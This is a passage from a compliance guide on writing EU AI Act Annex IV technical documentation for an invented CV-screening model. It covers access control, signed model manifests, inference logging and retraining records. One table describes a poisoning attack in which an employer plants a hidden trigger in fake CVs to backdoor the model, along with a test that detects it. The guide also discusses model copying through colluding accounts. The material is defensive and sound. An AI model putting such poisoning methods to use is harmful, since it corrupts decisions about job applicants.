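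Point 7 also covers other standards and technical specifications, so the company can list the draft there with its date. The entry should call it a draft, because CEN warns that the text "shall not be referred to as a European Standard". NIST's SP 800-53 belongs in the same list.

### Where the controls belong in Annex IV

The three groups of controls affect at least nine points of the annex:

| Point | What the documentation must cover | What the controls contribute |
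|---|---|---|
| 1 | The version and its relation to earlier ones, relevant software versions, instructions for use | Root digest, library versions, instructions about logs |
| 2(a) | Development steps and third-party tools | Suppliers, approved components and their signatures |
| 2(c) | The system's architecture | A diagram of where files move and where the service checks them |
| 2(d) | Training data, its provenance, labelling and cleaning | Digests of the data snapshots, and who can correct labels |
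| 2(g) | Test procedures, test logs and signed reports | Results of the security tests |
| **2(h)** | Cybersecurity measures | The main description of each control |
| 6 | Relevant changes during the system's life | Version history and release approvals |
| 7 | Standards applied, or a detailed alternative | SP 800-53 control numbers and the dated CEN drafts |
| 9 | How the provider evaluates performance after release | Inference logs, alarms and daily rescoring |

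The company should describe each control once, under point 2(h), and refer to that description everywhere else. If the documentation describes log retention in three places, someone will eventually update only two of them, and an authority will want to know which period the company uses.

Point 2(g) covers tests of compliance with the Act's other technical requirements as well as tests of accuracy, so it includes security tests. It also requires "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible, which means a provider can't omit reports of tests its controls failed.

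Point 2(b) requires the provider to explain any trade-offs it made to comply. If the company rounds scores to bands of five points to make copying slightly harder, it should explain there what recruiters lose.

The company may need to rewrite its monitoring plan under point 9 once the Commission publishes a template for it. The amending law, reproduced with annotations in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish the template and guidance. The rules apply to hiring systems only three months after that deadline, so the company should draft the plan before the template is published and move the contents into it later.

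### A structure from the draft cybersecurity standard

Annex IV doesn't specify how to organise the security description. Clause 12 of prEN 18282 offers a usable structure, with separate headings for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and instructions for use. Here is how one attack on the screening model, poisoned hiring reports, could appear under each heading:

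| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | The company retrains the model every month on outcomes that 2,000 employers report |
| Vulnerability | An employer controls the outcome and, by inventing an applicant, can also control the CV |
| Threat | A large employer puts a hidden trigger in invented CVs and reports the applicants as hired |
| Risk | Unlikely, because it takes many false reports, but serious, because anyone who knew the trigger could get a high score |
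| Measures and tests | No employer supplies more than 0.5% of the training data, and reviewers compare each candidate with a reference model. In a test, they plant a trigger and confirm that the comparison reveals it |
| Instructions for use | Employers must report real outcomes and say if someone has misused their account |

A vulnerability is a weakness in the system, while a threat is something that could exploit it. The distinction is useful because the company can often fix a vulnerability but can rarely control the people who might exploit it. The draft also has clauses on linking vulnerabilities, threats and measures. If the company draws those links, it can easily spot a threat with no measure against it, or an expensive measure that addresses no specific threat.

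The testing clause includes a heading for assumptions about what the attacker knows. The company should record these assumptions with every test result. An authority can learn little about a service that returns exact scores from a test in which the attacker sees only a yes or no.

In CEN's draft, a "control" is a measure that limits the consequences of an attack, as distinct from measures that prevent, detect, respond to or resolve one, while in NIST's catalogue the word covers every safeguard. Documentation that draws on both sources should define the term at the beginning to avoid confusion.

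The draft leaves out conventional security, so the company has to add its own section on accounts, registry permissions, servers and backups. That section can use the same six headings.

### Justifying a different measure

Some of the techniques in the finished standard may not suit every system. Under Principle 3 in the draft's introduction, the provider can apply an alternative measure where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it can justify that measure in the technical documentation. The principle doesn't define "reasonably attainable", so the provider has to argue that the technique isn't.

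Suppose the finished standard called for automatic detection of customers who work together to copy a model. The company could write:

- **Technique not used:** automatic detection of copying spread over several accounts.
- **Reason:** Khilar's experiments found no usable detector when 2.5% or fewer of the accounts were hostile. The company expects far fewer among its 2,000 customers.
- **Alternative:** staff confirm that each new customer is a real business, and look for shared bank accounts and addresses every month.
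- **Evidence:** in a test, staff received applications for ten invented businesses and rejected nine.
- **Remaining risk:** a real business can still copy the model slowly through its own account.
- **Review:** every 12 months, or sooner if someone publishes a better detector.

This justification is reasonable because someone could check each part of it and disagree. Writing "Automatic detection would be disproportionate for a company of our size" would not be reasonable, because it doesn't explain why detection would fail or give evidence that anything else works. The company can include cost in its argument, but it should then give the figure.

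The permission appears in Principle 3 of the draft, which concerns how to apply the standard, so it can't exempt a provider from Article 15. An alternative that leaves the model badly protected therefore fails, however well the company explains it.

### A model entry for the screening company

The entry below covers version 7 of the screening model, with root digest 5e1c…90ab. The head of security signed the entry on 3 December 2026. The company and all the results are invented.

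| | Access control | File integrity | Inference logging |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | An employee or thief alters labels or code, or releases an unreviewed model | Someone changes the weights, code or thresholds after approval | Someone copies the model or runs an unapproved one, and nobody can reconstruct what happened |
| **Control** | Minimum permissions for people and programs; two reviewers for each release | Signed manifest of every model artefact; the service refuses to load a package that doesn't match | One record per inference call, saved before the service returns the score; hourly checkpoint to an outside auditor |
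| **Where it operates** | Data stores, code repository, model registry | Serving process, before every load | Scoring service in all four countries |
| **NIST controls** | AC-06, CM-05 | SI-07, SR-04 | AU-02, AU-06 |
| **Evidence** | Permission review, 16 November; report 2d70…e91b | Failed-verification test, 2 December; report 8c15…3fa6 | Restoration drills, 24 and 26 November; reports f048…b2d9 and 17ea…605c |
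| **Test result** | Of 64 identities, three had permissions they didn't need, which the company removed that day. The systems refused 12 of 12 forbidden actions | The service refused 10 of 10 altered packages. The alert took two minutes to reach an engineer | The first drill restored all 50,000 records but couldn't match three of 20 CVs, because a key was missing from the backup. The second matched all 20 |
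| **Remaining risk** | Data engineers can edit applications alone; two reviewers could collude | The check can't find a backdoor from training, or a change made in memory | A compromised service could log false scores; about 2,000 recent records may have no checkpoint yet |
| **Owner** | Head of data engineering | Release manager | Head of security operations |

The owner is identified by job title because people leave, but each test report also needs the signature of a named person. Point 2(g) doesn't require a digital signature, but using one is a good idea because it would show whether anybody had changed the results later.

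The control numbers help a customer or auditor who already knows SP 800-53 find the requirements to check, but they don't show that the company meets them. Besides AC-06 and CM-05, the entry cites SI-07 (software and information integrity), SR-04 (provenance), AU-02 (which events to log) and AU-06 (reviewing the records). NIST's outline for predictive AI has guidance on only one of the six, AC-06, so the company should cite the main catalogue for the others.

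The company might also want to include the field in NIST's format for the assumptions behind each control. The access entry depends on the assumption that nobody has compromised the identity service, and the logging entry on the assumption that the outside auditor compares the checkpoints. Either assumption could be false without any of the listed tests revealing it.

### Evidence that a control worked

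A description of a control, such as "The serving process checks every model file before loading it", may have been true when someone wrote it, but an engineer may have later switched the check off to fix an urgent problem. Configuration settings are slightly better evidence because they show that the check was on at a certain time, but only a test can show that it stops a bad file.

Records of normal operation are weak evidence that the file integrity check works. Suppose the company's 20 servers each restart once a week and load the right model every time. After a year, the company has records of about 1,000 successful starts, but it would have the same records if the check accepted every file.

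A **failed-verification test** therefore gives the service packages it should refuse. The ten packages in the example entry are copies of version 7, each with one fault. Six have a change to one of the artefacts in the manifest: the weights, preprocessing code, feature order, thresholds, other configuration or software image. Of the other four, one has no signature, one has a valid signature from the wrong identity, one has an extra file that the manifest doesn't list, and one has an older approved version in place of the current one. The tester records whether the service refused each package, whether it did so before loading anything, and whether an engineer received the alert. The test should run on a separate server with the same settings as the live ones, because a live server that loaded a faulty model would send bad scores to employers.

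In a **permission review**, the reviewer lists the permissions that the policy service grants, compares them with the matrix in the documentation, and asks each manager to confirm the permissions of their own staff. The company can check whether managers read the list by adding an obviously wrong permission for an invented employee. If a manager approves it, that manager's other answers are very weak evidence. The tester should also sign in under each role and try actions that the matrix forbids, because a permission can be missing from the list and still work.

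Controls that rely on people need more trials than software controls do. A program that rejects an altered threshold once will normally reject it again, but an engineer who spots one bad label correction may miss the next. Suppose the company plants 20 wrong corrections, all prevented from taking effect, among the ordinary requests, and the second engineers reject 17. The measured rate is 85%, but with 20 trials the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. The report should give the number of trials as well as the percentage.

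In a log-restoration drill, someone restores one day's records from the backup to a clean machine, recalculates the hash chain and compares it with the auditor's checkpoint. They then choose 20 records at random and test whether they can find the CV, confirm its keyed digest, load the right version of the model and get the same score, since an applicant's lawyer would ask about each of these. The drill should use a day close to the end of the retention period, because lost keys and premature deletions are more likely to affect old records.

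The failed drill on 24 November makes the example entry more convincing because it shows that the test could detect a real fault, and that the company fixed the fault and repeated the test. If the documentation showed every control passing every test for three years, a reader could not tell whether the controls were very good or the tests were very easy.

The company should decide what counts as a pass before it runs a test. The acceptance criteria in the CEN draft are meant to ensure this. If the company waits until it has the results, it can easily describe an alert that took 40 minutes as "prompt".

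### What to include, refer to or leave out

Documentation that contained everything would be too large to read and dangerous to lose. The company can divide the material like this:

| Material | Where it goes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Permission matrix, manifest, version history | In the documentation | An authority needs them to understand the controls |
| Test logs and signed reports | In the documentation, as an annex | Point 2(g) lists them |
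| The 200 MiB model | Referred to by digest | The registry already stores and protects it |
| Training data snapshots | Referred to by digest | They contain applicants' personal data |
| Provenance records and access logs | Referred to by digest | They are long, and few readers need them |
| Alarm thresholds, unfixed weaknesses | In a restricted annex | They would help an attacker |
| Private keys, passwords, recovery codes | **Left out** | No reader needs them |

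A reference by digest should include the item's name, the hash function, the digest, the storage location and the date until which the company will keep the item. The company has to keep the model and the provenance records for as long as it keeps the documentation.

Training data is different, because data protection law may require the company to delete applications long before the ten years are over. The digest will then refer to data that no longer exists. The company should record the date and reason for the deletion, and make sure beforehand that the description under point 2(d) is useful without the data. The description should give the number of applications from each country, the period they cover, how employers labelled them and which records the company removed.

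Companies tend to be too secretive about how their controls work. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The same is true of most controls in this example. An attacker who learns that the company uses SHA-256 and requires two reviewers still can't produce a second approval or an altered file with the same hash.

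Detection is an exception, because a thief who knows the exact level that triggers an alarm can stay just below it. The main documentation can give the detector's measured error rates and put its settings in the restricted annex. The main documentation should list the annex by title and digest, so that an authority knows it exists and can ask for it. Leaving out a weakness altogether because it is embarrassing would make the documentation misleading.

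The company must also share the documentation with a recruitment agency that sells the model under its own name. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the Act's current text, this duty doesn't remove the protection of trade secrets and confidential business information. The company can therefore leave commercially sensitive parts out of the agency's version, as long as the agency can still tell whether the system complies.

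### Following one retraining through the documentation

Suppose the company assesses version 7 early, as practice for December 2027, and retrains the model in January 2027. The code is the same as before, with another month of applications in the data. The documentation changes as follows:

1. The training platform signs a provenance record for version 8 with the digests of the new data snapshots. The company adds a reference to it under point 2(d).
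2. The weights are different, so the manifest and its root digest are different too. The reviewers compare the two manifests and confirm that only the weights have changed.
3. The reviewers test the candidate and sign the reports, which go under point 2(g).
4. Someone decides whether the change is a substantial modification, and records the reasons.
5. The release program signs the manifest after both reviewers approve it, and obtains a timestamp.
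6. The company adds version 8 to the version history under points 1 and 6.

The new part of the version history could be quite short:

| | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Root digest | 5e1c…90ab | c27f…14de |
| Training finished | 2 December 2026 | 6 January 2027 |
| Applications | 71b0…c3e8 | 0b9d…7715 |
| Labels | e4a6…082f | 63ce…a140 |
| Code | 9f3e…17d2 | No change |
| Threshold | 60 | No change |
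| Accuracy on confirmed outcomes | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| Substantial modification? | First assessed version | No, within the retraining plan |

Some evidence remains valid for a new version of the model. The permission review from November still applies, because permissions don't depend on the model version. The company should repeat the accuracy tests for every new version, and the failed-verification test if the loading software has changed. NIST's outline suggests repeating vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at regular intervals.

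Over ten years, monthly releases will produce 120 versions. Nobody will maintain 120 complete copies by hand, so the company should keep the general description separate from the details of each version. An authority asking about version 7 must still be able to see the general description as it was in December 2026. The company therefore has to save every edition of that description and record which edition applied to each model.

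The documentation also needs protection against later changes. It contains the model's root digest, so the manifest can't also contain the documentation's digest, because neither digest could be calculated first. The company can instead sign and timestamp a separate statement that contains both digests. If anyone later alters the documentation or the manifest, its digest will no longer match the one in the statement.

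The procedure for making these updates belongs in the company's quality management system. The Greek standards body ELOT's page for the draft quality management standard, *prEN 18286*, lists clauses on product documentation and changes to AI systems. The program that searches the inference log for unapproved digests can also check for releases missing from the version history.

### Is the new version a substantial modification?

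Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, so a provider with monthly releases needs to know whether each release counts as one. Under Article 3(23), a change counts only if the provider didn't plan it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance or the intended purpose. CEN's draft logging standard reproduces this definition almost unchanged.

A provider can therefore keep routine retraining outside the definition by planning it. The plan belongs under point 2(f) of Annex IV, which calls for a detailed description of "pre-determined changes to the AI system and its performance", along with the technical measures that keep the system compliant. A statement such as "We will retrain the model periodically" isn't detailed enough. The screening company's plan might allow monthly retraining with the same code, inputs and threshold, provided accuracy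 falls by no more than one percentage point overall and two points for any group the company tests separately.

The company should measure those limits from version 7, the version it assessed. Otherwise, small monthly losses could add up even if every release stayed within the plan.

| Change | In the plan? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining within the limits | Yes | No |
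| Retraining that lowers accuracy for women by four points | No | Probably, and the company shouldn't release it |
| A new input taken from video interviews | No | Probably, because it affects accuracy, data and bias |
| Use of the scores to choose employees for promotion | No | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |
| A move from SHA-256 to SHA-3 in the manifest | No | Probably not, if all the checks still work |

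The last row depends on what it means to "affect" compliance. Read literally, the word includes improvements, so a provider that made an unplanned improvement to its security would need a new assessment. This would discourage urgent fixes, and the EU is unlikely to have intended that. It is safer to include security updates in the plan from the beginning and to require the provider to repeat the relevant tests after each one.

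The company should write down its answer even when it is obvious. For version 8, two sentences are enough to say that the change was in the plan and that the results were within the limits. The company needs to record and date the decision before the release. If the only explanation dates from after a complaint, an authority may reasonably suspect that nobody considered the question at the time.

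### The simplified form for smaller companies

Small and medium-sized companies can give the information in Annex IV in a simplified way. The July 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps. ACT (2026), an industry group for small technology companies, describes these as having fewer than 750 employees and a turnover under €150 million. The screening company would now qualify if it had 400 employees and a turnover of €60 million.

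A company that chooses the simplified route must use a form that the Commission is to create, and notified bodies must accept it. Article 11 sets no deadline for the form, although the template for the monitoring plan has one. ACT complained in late July 2026 that companies still lacked practical tools and templates. Without the form, a small company cannot take the simplified route and should prepare the full documentation.

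The form will simplify how a company presents the information, but the company will still need the same security. A 20-person provider that scores 50,000 applicants a day can harm as many people as a large one, and Article 15 applies to both. Even the shortest form will presumably have a box for cybersecurity measures. A company can shorten an entry like the one above to fit, but if it has only ever filled in the box, it may have no evidence to show when an authority asks for more.

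There are also concessions on the quality management system, which under Article 17 should be implemented in proportion to the provider's size. Small and medium-sized companies can also simplify certain elements, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the law. Small mid-caps don't get this second concession. These rules could matter more than the form. ACT cites Commission estimates that compliance for one high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros, and much of that probably pays for doing the work rather than writing it up.

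### What to tell employers about logs

The instructions for use are part of the technical documentation, but employers also receive them. Under the general requirement on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* page, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The same article covers explaining how to collect, store and interpret logs. Both CEN drafts have separate clauses for instructions for use.

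An employer that uses the hosted service needs to know little about the inference log, because the company keeps it. In the instructions, the company should explain which records it holds, how long it keeps them, and how to request one after a complaint. It should also ask the employer to save the request identifier and the signed receipt with each score.

An employer that runs the model on its own machines has to keep the log itself. Its instructions could include the following:

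- Leave logging switched on. The model stops scoring if it can't save a record, so set an alert for when the disk is 80% full.
- Keep the log for 12 months. The law sets a minimum of six, but applicants may complain later than that.
- Let the software send its hourly checkpoint to the auditor, and contact us if it reports a failure.
- Allow only people who handle complaints, audits or security to read the log.
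- To answer a complaint, export the applicant's records with the tool provided. Don't edit or move the original log.
- If a record has the warning "date unreadable", read the CV yourself before relying on the score.
- Don't change the threshold or any other model artefact.

The company chose the 12-month period itself and should explain why, since each employer has to justify how long it keeps personal data. The instruction about the threshold protects the employer too. An unplanned change that affected compliance could be a substantial modification, and under Article 25 an employer that makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties.

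Instructions that go to 2,000 employers won't stay secret, and a rival with a customer account will get a copy. The instructions should include everything an honest employer needs to run the log properly, but not which query patterns trigger an alarm.
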